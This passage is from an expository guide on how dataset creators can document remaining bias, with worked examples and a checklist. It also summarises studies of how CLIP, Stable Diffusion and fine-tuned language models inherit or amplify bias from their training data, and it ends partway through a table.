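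More recent studies show little sign of improvement. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) checked the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices against 143 indicators in *TEDI*. Only a few of the datasets had documentation on harmful content, consent or privacy. Creators who had collected their data directly or through crowdsourcing were more likely to cover these matters than those who had scraped it from the web, yet users need this information most when data is scraped.

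*AdaQE-CG* (2026), which presents a system for writing dataset cards automatically, found that popular datasets tend to have more complete cards and that datasets with crowdsourced annotations tend to have less complete ones (a correlation of −0.38). Hutiri and colleagues' seemingly contradictory finding concerns how creators collected the data and whether they covered ethical questions, while this correlation concerns annotation and the completeness of the whole card.

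### Objections

Many disclosures are so general that they would fit any dataset. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners short of time sometimes copy text from another system's documentation. Studies of model cards, the equivalent pages for trained models, show the same tendency. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when developers adapt an existing model, the new card is about 5,000 characters shorter than the original and more often contains wording typical of automatically generated text.

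This is an objection to bad disclosures, and creators can test a disclosure by asking whether it would still be true of another dataset. The STR-2022 statement does moderately well. It would fit most datasets that rely on human ratings, but it at least explains how the raters' biases could have affected the scores. Empty statements still do some harm, because readers who have seen dozens will probably skip the next one, even if it is informative.

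A more serious complaint is that disclosure shifts responsibility to users who are not equipped to take it on. The STR-2022 creators advise users to check their own systems for bias. But as *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) points out, datasets are often far too large to check all the data by hand. Users also lack the creators' records, such as individual annotators' answers, and usually cannot ask about them. Winecoff and Bogen describe this problem for teams that build on another organisation's model, and dataset users face much the same one.

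Leaving the checks to users also wastes time. If 50 teams each had to read a random sample of 3,000 items from a dataset, together they would spend more than 400 hours learning what its creators could have learned in about eight. But only the users know what they are building, and a bias that is harmless in a spelling checker may matter a great deal in a hiring tool. It seems fair for creators to measure what is in the data and for users to test what their system does with it. Creators can reasonably advise users to "check for bias" if they also provide their own figures.

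Disclosure can also excuse weak screening, since writing a paragraph about bias takes less work than looking for it. Some of the curators complained of "ethics washing", in which organisations talk about fairness for marketing but change little. Creators do face real constraints. One curator struggled to find medical experts to label X-rays and other scans even at $75 to $100 an hour, and another spent two years downloading data by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection. But creators can also cite limited resources to justify doing little or no screening.

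Saying nothing would be no better, because it takes even less effort and hides weak screening, which a detailed disclosure makes visible. Saggion and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for a very detailed analysis, and they report checking 270 suggestions in datasets with 1,100 difficult words and at least ten annotators for each. Readers can therefore see that most of the suggestions went unchecked. But creators who can quote an offensive item in a paper can also delete it from the dataset, so disclosure does not excuse leaving in items that they have already found and have no reason to keep.

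### Whether users read disclosures and act on them

There is little direct evidence on why creators disclose bias they could not remove, and the best of it comes from a small experiment. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine learning engineers a problem and some sample data, and asked them to think aloud for about 25 minutes. In the scenario, a chain of jewellery shops wanted to recognise repeat thieves on camera and predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd had deliberately chosen pictures that showed mostly white men. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, which acknowledged this imbalance and noted that the people pictured may not have consented to the use of their images.

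Ten of the 11 engineers given a datasheet read at least some of it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time. The timing is more persuasive, because four of the seven raised their first concern while reading the datasheet.

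Fewer engineers went on to decide what to do, and they disagreed. Some wanted the pictures to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and two considered darkening the skin of people in the existing pictures.

One engineer skimmed the datasheet, joking about not caring, but began to feel uncomfortable on reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. Another was somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed, and took it as a sign that people had already raised their concerns. Critics of disclosure worry about this reaction, although this engineer went on to spend longer than anyone else thinking through the ethical problems.

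People at work probably read less carefully than volunteers in an experiment. Winecoff and Bogen report that many practitioners look at documentation only briefly before asking someone. They also found limited evidence that documentation leads to better outcomes.

Documentation writers may also leave out what readers need. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer the datasheet questions for a dataset they had worked with. The participants found documentation useful but did not connect the questions with responsible AI. They thought more about whether people were allowed to use the data than about whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong.

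### The decision before release

Many users will skim the disclosure or never see it, so creators should not rely on it to prevent serious harm. They can also keep fixing the dataset, restrict access to it or decide not to release it.

Suppose a dataset's creators find five unwanted items in a random sample of 3,000 from their 500,000 items, which suggests that about 830 remain. Their next step depends more on what the five items are than on that estimate.

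If three of the five contain the same insult, the creators should search for it, remove the items that use it and draw a new sample. More screening is worthwhile if the unwanted items share something searchable or the dataset is small enough to read in full. It stops being worthwhile when removing each one also removes many acceptable items, especially if most of those are about one group.

If the five are mildly insulting jokes with nothing in common, releasing the dataset with a disclosure is probably best. Open release lets outsiders check the data, and a benchmark is of little use unless all researchers can run it. The creators should publish their estimate and describe the kind of item they found.

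If the items expose private details or could help someone cause harm, restricting access makes more sense. Wu and colleagues reviewed 238 papers and found 20 whose creators vetted each request for the data, in some cases because it contained health records, deepfakes or satellite images. Vetting also lets creators know who has the data, so they can tell those people about errors. But somebody has to handle the requests for years, and curators found it hard to get money for maintenance. Restricting access also means fewer people can audit the dataset. If the sensitive items are easy to separate, creators can restrict only those and release the rest openly.

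If even one of the five is illegal to distribute, such as an image of child sexual abuse, the creators must not release the dataset as it stands, even with a disclosure. One curator said people had found links to such images in a widely used benchmark dataset. Another had worked on a clinical dataset before learning that French privacy law did not allow its release. Creators should also hold back a dataset if they do not understand what kind of harm remains in it, or if that harm would hurt people in the dataset's most likely use.

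In doubtful cases, waiting or starting with restricted access is safer, because creators can still open up the dataset later. Zhao and colleagues note that even updating or retracting a dataset does little to stop people from using the versions they already have.

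## Writing the disclosure

Several standard formats give dataset creators questions or headings to use when writing a disclosure, and some conferences expect answers. But creators can complete every part of a format and still leave readers unable to tell how much unwanted content remains or which groups it concerns.

### The main formats

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018 so that users could judge, among other things, "what biases might be reflected in systems built on the software". The original format had nine elements, including why the creators chose the texts, which language varieties the texts contain, and who wrote and annotated them. Details about annotators help users assess the kind of bias that the STR-2022 creators suspected in their scores. The original format had no element for known limitations.

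In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe revising the format after a three-day online workshop in May 2020. The 38 participants, from 16 countries, brought 29 datasets to document. They suggested a section on limitations, and the second version includes one among its 15 elements. Participants also interviewed each other about their datasets, and the researchers found that an outsider's questions were effective at drawing out useful detail. Creators can easily do the same by having a colleague who has not worked on the dataset read the draft disclosure and ask "how many?" and "about whom?"

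*Datasheets for Datasets* covers data of any kind. It includes a question about whether the data, "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Creators who answer yes only have to explain why, so "the images come from the web" is a complete answer, even though it omits how much of this content there is and which groups it affects. Other questions cover errors, the subpopulations in the data, anything that could lead to stereotyping, tasks to avoid, and whom to contact.

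Readers have to collect these answers from several parts of the datasheet. The researchers spread the questions out because product teams at two large companies, who tried an early version, tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section. The researchers point out that finding unwanted bias often requires demographic labels, which creators may not have. Creators who could not run a check for this reason should say so, since readers may take a blank answer to mean that no bias was found.

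Hugging Face's dataset card template has headings for out-of-scope uses and for "bias, risks, and limitations". The card appears on the download page, but creators may leave any section empty.

Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset in a file that programs can read. Its responsible AI extension includes the fields `rai:dataBiases`, for known biases, and `rai:dataLimitations`, for known limits and uses that the creators advise against. A search tool can find datasets that have these fields, but the fields contain free text, so programs accept vague entries as well as precise ones.

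The table shows where a creator can put each piece of information about residual bias.

| Information | Datasheet section | Hugging Face card | Croissant field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Collection process | Source data | `rai:dataCollection` |
| Filters | Preprocessing | Data collection and processing | `rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol` |
| Unwanted content and groups affected | Composition | Bias, risks, and limitations | `rai:dataBiases` |
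| Uses to avoid | Uses | Out-of-scope use | `rai:dataLimitations` |
| Contact and corrections | Maintenance | Dataset card contact | `rai:dataReleaseMaintenancePlan` |

None of the three has a separate field for the number of unwanted items, so creators have to remember to include it.

### What conferences require

In 2021 and 2022, the NeurIPS track for dataset papers recommended a datasheet, data statement or similar label, according to McMillan-Major and colleagues. In 2025 it required a Croissant file for new datasets, but only encouraged authors to fill in the responsible-AI fields. Hugging Face generates the basic file automatically, but creators have to add those fields by hand. The organisers revise their rules every year, so authors should check the current call for papers.

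Conferences also use checklists, which authors can satisfy with very little information. *OBELICS* (2023) introduced a collection of 141 million English web pages with their images. The checklist at the end of the paper includes a question on whether the authors discussed personal information or offensive content. They answered yes, explained that the dataset might contain offensive material because such material is prevalent on the web, and admitted that they took no deliberate measures to remove personal information. The answer is honest, but anyone who knew that the pages came from the web could have guessed most of it.

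Most conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) use a shared review system, ACL Rolling Review, which requires every paper to have a limitations section. Authors also complete a checklist, which includes a question about the steps they took to check their data for offensive content and for information that identifies people. Asking what steps they took is better than asking whether they "discussed" the subject, because even the answer "none" is informative.

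A limitations section can still leave out bias altogether. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna et al., 2023) presents a large benchmark that tests whether language models understand negation. Its limitations section covers low-quality sentences and untested prompting methods. The warning about offensive sentences appears in a separate ethics statement, which ACL venues have generally treated as optional.

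### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more than any conference does, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data that could keep them from complying.

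The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The law therefore does not require a dataset to be free of all residual bias. Article 10 as adopted also lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. This partly addresses the shortage of demographic labels, but only for high-risk systems.

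These duties fall on the company that provides the system. A university group that publishes a benchmark has none under Article 10 unless it also provides such a system. But if a company tests its hiring software on that benchmark, it has to examine the benchmark for bias. A disclosure with figures and named groups would give the company a starting point that a sentence saying only that bias may remain would not.

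The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

### Three disclosures compared

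The negation benchmark by García-Ferrero and colleagues contains 381,300 sentences, which a program generated from templates and WordNet. WordNet records, for example, that a bill is part of a bird, which gives the true sentence "Bills may be part of birds." The program made false sentences by replacing one of the linked words with a random one.

Their ethics statement warns that the results may include offensive or biased sentences, either because of biases in WordNet or by accident in the random selection. The warning is short but useful because it identifies two separate causes. Random selection can produce an insult from harmless words, for instance by pairing a nationality with a crime. The benchmark would label the resulting affirmative sentence false, but readers of the data would still see it.

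The statement doesn't name any group that the sentences might insult or give the number of offensive sentences. Two native English speakers judged whether each sentence in a random sample of 220 was true, grammatical, understandable and plausible, but not whether it was offensive. If they had also checked for offensiveness and found no offensive sentences, the researchers could have reported with 95% confidence that at most about 5,200 of the 381,300 sentences were offensive.

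They might even have been able to check everything. The sentences come from only 4,100 WordNet links, an average of 93 sentences per link. If each link has one random counterpart, there are about 8,200 word pairings, which one person could read in about 23 hours at ten seconds each. Creators who generate items from templates should see whether they can check the underlying word pairings instead of every item before they write that some bias may remain.

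The creators of *OBELICS* could not have read every document, so they screened the dataset with word lists, a classifier for pornographic images and a list of banned terms in web addresses. They then inspected 250 documents by hand and found no pornographic or similar images. But an appendix describes a cluster of documents about pornographic films that includes pornographic images, as well as clusters of advertisements for sex workers and reports of shootings. The creators write that, in their experience, such documents are "a small proportion" of the dataset.

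These two findings are consistent. If the 250 documents were a random sample, finding no such images in them is compatible with up to 1.2% of the dataset, or about 1.7 million documents, containing them. Readers who see only the main text could easily conclude that the filter had worked perfectly. The creators provide an interactive map of 11 million of the documents, sorted by topic, where users can look for unwanted clusters. They mention "unintended biases" and "under-representation of certain demographics" in the data but don't name any group. They also compared the output of a model trained on OBELICS by gender and race, and report, for example, that it associated men more often than women with words such as "financial" and "software".

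Aubin and colleagues provide by far the most complete disclosure of the three for MONET, their collection of 103.8 million captioned images. The disclosure includes a full datasheet and the number of images from each of nine sources. They also had a vision-language model label about 5 million randomly chosen images for features such as apparent age, skin tone and cultural origin. In that sample, European and North American settings dominate, adults greatly outnumber children and older people, and both the lightest and the darkest skin tones are under-represented.

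MONET's creators also rule out specific uses, including surveillance, identifying people and targeting individuals by the demographic attributes in the labels. Naming these uses is clearer than general advice to act responsibly, although the dataset's Apache 2.0 licence contains no such restrictions. The creators give a contact for people who want their pictures removed.

The disclosure includes no estimate of how many unsafe images remain. The datasheet answer on offensive content is a list of the filters and a warning that some unsafe images may have got through. People could have estimated the number by checking a few thousand images from the same random sample of 5 million.

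| | García-Ferrero and colleagues | *OBELICS* | Aubin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | WordNet and random selection | Web pages | Nine named sources, mostly from the web |
| Groups | Notes only that concepts from non-English-speaking communities may be missing | "Certain demographics" in the data; gender and race in a trained model's output | Skews by origin, skin tone and age |
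| Checks after filtering | 220 sentences, but not for offence | 250 documents | Images similar to known unsafe ones, and 5 million labelled by a model |
| Amount left | Not given | "A small proportion" | Not given |
| Uses to avoid | Not given | Not given | Surveillance, identification, targeting individuals |

A prospective user can learn from all three where the unwanted content probably came from, but only Aubin and colleagues give enough detail to rule the dataset out for a particular purpose. None lets a user estimate how many offensive items to expect.

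### Avoiding stereotypes by design, or collecting them

Some creators can prevent part of the problem when they design the dataset. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,776 pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single detail, such as the colour of a tin. The benchmark excludes changes to a person's age, gender or emotion, so no pair tests whether a model can tell a man from a woman, and a model cannot score better by using a stereotype to do so.

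They said they excluded such changes to maintain experimental control, since the changes are subjective and hard to make without altering anything else. The images still show people, however. Some pairs change a person's action or pose, or swap the roles of two characters, and the AI models that wrote and drew the scenes could have cast men and women in stereotyped roles. One of the researchers reviewed every candidate pair, and 511 of 2,287 failed. But the four review criteria concerned whether the edit was accurate and the caption matched, so the review did not check for stereotypes.

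All 1,776 pairs come from 80 scenes, so one stereotyped scene would recur in about 22 pairs. But anyone can look through 80 pictures in 15 minutes. A short paragraph could state how many scenes include people and who does what in them, which would be more useful than a general warning.

*StereoTales*, by Le Jeune and colleagues, collects stereotypes on purpose. Its harmful associations are therefore findings, not residue, but the same reporting format would suit a disclosure well. The researchers name the group, the attribute and how widespread the link is. For example, all 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, and 10 linked high income with being Jewish. They also state who judged the harm and what rating counted as harmful. Readers who disagree with that threshold can apply another one to the published ratings.

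Their results also show why a disclosure should list the languages the creators checked. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Creators who test only the English part of a multilingual dataset and find nothing have therefore learned little about the rest.

Each dataset's design determines which uses make sense. CompoSET cannot show whether a model confuses men with women because it does not test for that. Stories selected to reveal stereotypes would be a poor choice for training a story-writing model unless the developer first removed the harmful ones.

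### Common faults

The most common fault is to give no number. Words such as "small" and "rare" do not help much with large datasets. Aubin and colleagues report that stereotypical depictions were rare in the images they labelled. If "rare" meant one in a thousand, MONET would contain about 104,000 such depictions. Creators who have no estimate should say so rather than use an adjective.

Another fault is failing to name the affected groups. "Certain demographics" could mean older people, speakers of a dialect or a religious minority, so someone building a service for any of these groups cannot tell whether the bias affects their users. Creators may hesitate to name a group for fear of repeating an insult, but they can usually describe the problem without quoting the offensive text, for instance by writing that several captions present migrants as dishonest.

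Some disclosures contradict a dataset's stated use. Suppose a team presents a collection of job advertisements as a resource for building recruitment tools, then says on the last page that it is unsuitable for employment decisions. A company that reads only the first page will use it for those decisions. The creators need to correct the description on the first page, because a warning elsewhere cannot fix it.

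A milder version is recommending a remedy that users cannot apply. Aubin and colleagues suggest using their demographic labels to rebalance MONET, but the labels cover only about 5% of the images. They acknowledge this and leave labelling the rest to future work. Until then, users who want to rebalance the whole collection have to label about 99 million images themselves.

Creators may also use vague wording to protect themselves. *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges that the information in a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risks, and a company's lawyers may well prefer "may contain biases" to a count. This is a real drawback of precise disclosure, but creators who have the count and withhold it leave their users to discover the problem in a product.

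### A checklist

The comparison suggests the following checks for a draft disclosure:

- Name the source of the unwanted content and the step that could have let it in.
- State the rule for what counts as unwanted.
- Give the name, version and threshold of each filter, and the number of items it removed.
- Report a random sample drawn after the last filter, with its size, the number of unwanted items found, the estimate for the whole dataset and an upper limit.
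- State what the reviewers looked for, since a check of grammar is not a check for offence.
- Name the groups that the unwanted items concern, and any association left in the data on purpose, with its size and the reason for keeping it.
- List the groups, languages and combinations that nobody tested.
- Name unsuitable uses, and compare them with the uses that the paper's introduction promotes.
- Recommend only remedies that users can apply with the files in the release.
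- Give the version of the dataset and a contact for reports.

Not every creator will be able to complete every line. "Not tested" is an acceptable entry, and much better than leaving the line out.

### A vague sentence rewritten

Lantern, an invented benchmark for comparing models that describe pictures, consists of 500,000 captioned news photographs. Suppose its creators wrote, "Some undesirable attribute alignments may remain." That sentence would fit almost any collection of captions, and it covers only associations, although individual offensive captions may remain too.

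The creators have in fact done a good deal of checking, including the random sample of 3,000 items with five unwanted ones whose estimate and upper limit appeared earlier. A full statement could read as follows:

> **Remaining bias in Lantern, version 1.0.** Lantern contains 500,000 photographs and captions from English-language news sites in Britain, Ireland and the United States, published between 2015 and 2024. Editors chose which events to photograph, which affects how often each group appears in captions about crime. We counted a caption as unwanted if it used a slur or expressed a stereotype as the writer's own view, but accepted captions that only report someone else's prejudice. We searched for 180 slurs and read every match, then read every caption that the Sift 2.1 toxicity classifier scored above 0.8. We removed 5,900 items. Two people then read 3,000 randomly chosen captions and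 found five unwanted ones, which suggests that about 830 remain in the dataset, with a 95% upper limit of about 1,750. The readers caught 80 of 100 unwanted captions planted as a test, so the true figures may be about a quarter higher. Three of the five captions presented migrants as dishonest, one mocked a man's stammer, and one insulted older women. We have deleted all five. We did not check the photographs themselves for offensive content. We also tested 20 groups, defined by nationality, migration status, gender or age, for links with 10 attributes. Crime words appear in 84 of the 4,000 captions about asylum seekers, compared with 40 expected by chance. Most of the 84 report detention under immigration law. We kept them because they are accurate, and list them in a separate file. We did not test groups defined by religion, disability or sexual orientation, groups named in fewer than 100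 captions, or combinations of groups. For a group named in only 100 captions, we had a four-in-five chance of detecting crime words at nine times the expected rate, and less chance of detecting a weaker link. We ask people not to use Lantern to train or select systems that assess individuals, for example in policing, immigration or hiring. Products for children need stricter filtering. Users can report unwanted items by number to the data editor, whose address is on the download page, and we publish confirmed reports with each new version.

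A company building a tool for immigration officers now knows to choose other data. A researcher who disagrees with the decision to keep the 84 captions can open the file and delete about 45 of them, which would bring asylum seekers' share of the crime-word captions down to roughly the level expected by chance. Someone working on software for disabled people can see that nobody tested for links with disability and that one of the five captions mocked a speech impairment, so it would be sensible to check that part of the data first.

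The statement is about 350 words long, and many people will not read it all. Data statements originally came in a long form and a short form, with the second meant for papers that use the dataset. The Lantern creators could likewise put a summary at the top of the download page: "About 830 of the 500,000 captions, and possibly more than 1,750, contain slurs or stereotypes, several of them about migrants. Do not use this dataset for systems that assess individuals." They could also copy the relevant parts into the Croissant fields, so that people who find the dataset through a search tool see the same figures.

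## What models trained on the data inherit

The creators of Lantern, a hypothetical benchmark, kept 84 accurate captions that mention asylum seekers together with crime words. A model trained on Lantern may learn to associate the two, whether less strongly than the captions do, equally strongly or more strongly. Developers usually train a model in more than one round, and later rounds can overwrite what it learned earlier. How much of the remaining bias reaches a finished product therefore depends on how developers use the data in training.

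### How a model picks up an association

A captioning model learns to predict each word of a caption from the picture and the preceding words. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the words people wrote more probable. In the example of 10,000 captions, 2% of group A's captions contain a crime word, compared with 0.75% of everyone else's. If nothing in the pictures besides group membership helps to predict these words, the model minimizes its average error by giving them a probability of about 2% for group A and 0.75% for everyone else. It will learn this link between group A and crime words even if every caption is accurate and polite.

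CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists for matching pairs more similar and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. If "suspect" occurs disproportionately in captions of group A, the model matches captions to pictures better overall when it associates the word slightly more with pictures of group A.

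Pictures usually contain clues other than a person's apparent ethnicity. If handcuffs predict "arrested" much better, using ethnicity improves the model's predictions less. Girrbach and colleagues point out that bias can also spread indirectly, between words that often occur together, even if only one of them occurs with a particular group. A model might connect group A with "burglar" because many captions pair "burglar" with "gang", and "gang" with group A. Counting group A's captions that contain "burglar" would not reveal this.

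The way a developer turns a model's probabilities into output also affects how much bias appears. A captioning model that always writes the most probable word will almost never write "suspect" if that word has a probability of 2%, so the link disappears from its captions but remains in its weights. When only two answers are plausible, the same rule can exaggerate a link instead.

### Bias amplification

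Bias amplification occurs when a model's output links a group with an attribute more strongly than the data does. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, measure it with a formula that Wang and Russakovsky proposed in 2021, which can be written as:

BiasAmp = average over all pairs (a, t) of s(a, t) × [P_model(t | a) − P_data(t | a)]

Here a is a group and t is an answer. P_data(t | a) is the share of the group's items whose correct answer is t, and P_model(t | a) is the share that the model answers with t. The sign s(a, t) is +1 if the group and the answer occur together in the data more often than expected by chance, and −1 otherwise. The result is therefore positive if the model exaggerates the existing links on average, and negative if it weakens them.

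Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of hospital staff, half of them women. Of the women, 60% are nurses and 40% are doctors, and the percentages are reversed for the men. In half of each group's pictures, the equipment makes the job obvious and the model always gets it right. In the other half, the person's gender is the only clue, and the model can use it in several ways.

| What the model does in unclear pictures | Women called nurses | Men called nurses | BiasAmp | Correct answers |
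|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender and guesses at random | 55% | 45% | −0.05 | 75% |
| Guesses in the proportions found in the data | 60% | 40% | 0 | 76% |
| Always picks the likelier job | 80% | 20% | +0.20 | 80% |

In the last row, the model labels 60% of the women in the clear pictures and all of the women in the unclear ones as nurses. That averages 80%, which is 20 points more than in the data. The other three pairs also shift by 20 points in the stereotyped direction, so the average shift is +0.20.

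The model that amplifies bias the most is also the most accurate, so developers who select models only for accuracy will tend to choose ones that amplify bias. The problem is worst when pictures are unclear. If the job were obvious in every picture, all three models would reproduce the data.

A model can score zero and still be unfair. If 95% of the nurses in a dataset are women, a model that copies that proportion exactly scores zero. The formula also averages over all pairs, so a model that exaggerates one link and weakens another can score close to zero.

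### From LAION-400M to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M partly to find out how well counts in a dataset predict the bias of models trained on it. They used two published lists of words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". To get reliable counts, they kept only words that occurred at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from the other.

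For each word, they took the captions that contained it and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the share of these pictures that showed women.

They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated each word with women or men. They took the word's average similarity to pictures of women, subtracted its average similarity to pictures of men, and divided by the standard deviation of all the similarities. They prompted Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, with phrases such as "A picture of a sailor". They aimed to collect 100 pictures per word that showed exactly one person of recognisable gender, and calculated the share that showed women.

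The table gives the results for the longer word list. R² is the share of the word-to-word variation in model bias that a straight line through the data accounts for.

| Model | Pictures used for the test | Correlation with data bias | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | From LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | From two other collections | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 | Generated by the model | 0.80 | 0.64 and 0.63 |

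Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias, though one CLIP figure is slightly below that range. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models. The correlations were lower for the shorter word list, probably because it contains more general words, such as adjectives, that often describe things other than people. Fitting curves instead of straight lines improved R² by only one to three percentage points.

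The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white. Racial bias remains a concern, since the audit had already found strong links between crime words and some ethnic groups in the same data, and nobody knows how closely the models reproduce those links.

For gender, the test gives creators a good reason to count associations before release, because the counts predict fairly well which words a model will associate with women and which with men. But it does not prove that the associations caused the bias, because nobody changed LAION-400M and trained a second model to see whether the bias changed too. Large web collections also resemble each other, so the counts from one may predict the bias of a model trained on another. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

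A high correlation also doesn't show whether a model copies the bias or amplifies it. Suppose women appear in 40%, 50% and 60% of the training pictures for three occupations, and in 20%, 50% and 80% of the pictures a model generates. The correlation is 1, but the model has tripled the first and third occupations' distance from an even split.

An R² of 0.64 does not mean that 64% of a model's stereotyped output comes from the data, because the unexplained part may include indirect links in the data, effects of the training method and measurement error. Some errors could also raise the correlation. One of the models that labelled the examples for the dataset's gender classifier also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures, so the same mistake in both sets of labels, such as marking people with short hair as male, would make the two sets of results look more alike.

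### What happens when developers adapt a model

Many developers connect CLIP to a language model so that the combined system can answer questions about pictures or describe them. Ramos and colleagues tested whether a more biased CLIP makes the combined system more biased.

The researchers started with 29 published CLIP models and selected ten with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, through a small network that translates CLIP's output into a form Phi-3 can use. They trained only this network, with the same data and settings for all ten systems, so the CLIP model was the main difference between them.

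The researchers measured bias before and after adaptation. Some measures compared performance across groups, such as whether a model answered questions about men and women equally well. Others tested for stereotyped links, such as whether a search for a neutral phrase like "a smart person" returned too many faces from one group. Combining these measures with gender, age, skin tone and ethnicity gave 28 comparisons.

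None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias before adaptation and skin-tone bias afterwards, and most of the others were weak. When a CLIP model performed better on pictures of lighter-skinned people, the system built on it did not reliably do the same.

Ramos and colleagues explain this by convergence. Because Phi-3 stays the same, the connecting network has to convert every CLIP's output into the form that Phi-3 takes as input, which makes the ten systems more alike. They checked this by comparing how the models represented the same pictures. The average similarity between two models rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 afterwards, and the spread shrank to less than a fifth of its earlier size. If the systems represent pictures in nearly the same way, little of the difference in bias between the original CLIPs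 remains.

This explanation is plausible, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A rank correlation between ten pairs has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 less than a third of the time. The bias measures are also unstable. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias across a whole picture collection had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. Some tests used different pictures before and after adaptation, which may have hidden a real relationship.

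Convergence does not remove bias either, because ten systems can become almost identical and all share the same stereotype, which might come from Phi-3 or from the data used to adapt them. The result suggests that developers gain little by choosing the least biased CLIP model for this kind of system, so they still have to test the system they build.

According to Ramos and colleagues, earlier studies found that a model's bias depends heavily on the data used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In 2022, Steed and colleagues found that the bias of fine-tuned text models depended much more on the fine-tuning data than on the original model, but changing the bias in that data only affected models without any pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky reported in 2023 that a vision model's original bias can persist after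 fine-tuning, but only if the fine-tuning data is scarce or itself biased.

These findings are compatible with the LAION-400M test, which covers the step from a dataset to the model trained on it. Ramos and colleagues studied the next step, from that model to an adapted one. Girrbach and colleagues compared thousands of words within each model to find which ones it associates with women, while Ramos and colleagues compared the overall bias scores of ten models. All ten could associate "nurse" with women and "sailor" with men, as in the data, and still have similar overall scores. Neither study followed individual words from the original dataset to an adapted model's answers, which would be the most informative test.

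The fine-tuning results matter to benchmark creators because a benchmark's training split is usually used for fine-tuning. These splits can be as small as STR-2022, which has 5,500 sentence pairs. A few thousand biased items can make up much of the data in a model's final round of training, but they would be a negligible part of a web-scale pretraining dataset.

### Experiments that vary the dose

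In two experiments, researchers varied the amount of unwanted text in the training data and compared the resulting models. This comes closer to showing the effect of cleaner data, which correlations cannot show.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Llama 3.1, write deliberately biased text. They mixed it with real data so that the biased text made up 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the total, then fine-tuned the same model on each mixture. For gender bias, the data consisted of 3,600 short biographies of people in six professions, and one test was to identify a person's profession from a biography.

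Accuracy rose for men and fell for women at every dose and with every type of biased text. Even the 5% dose was fewer than 200 biographies. The fine-tuned models also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but the increase was usually larger for men. When the researchers trained each new model on text written by the previous one, the bias grew, and performance eventually declined for the majority group too.

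Text that openly compared groups had some of the worst effects, but so did text that only implied a group through context. Associations that look harmless in individual items can therefore still affect a model after fine-tuning.

In tests involving four cultures, doses of 10% and 20% biased text generally improved performance on hate speech detection and similar tasks. The researchers suggest that the additional text helped the model generalise and pick up cultural nuances. But it also made models worse at recognising misogyny and homophobia, tasks the researchers consider more directly related to bias.

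The experiment does not fully separate the effect of bias from that of model-written text, because both increased together. The researchers also tested model-written biographies without deliberate gender cues, and these produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. A neutral prompt may therefore not avoid the problem when creators use a language model to write items.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models with a billion weights on C4, the filtered web text described earlier, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so a loss of clean data could not explain the results.

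Without any correction, more 4chan text generally made the models more toxic. The researchers then tried four corrections, the first of which was a prompt asking for respectful answers. For the second and third, they trained the models further, either on examples of good answers or on pairs of better and worse ones. The fourth was steering, in which a program finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' output for one set of prompts, as scored by Perspective API from 0 to 100.

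| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
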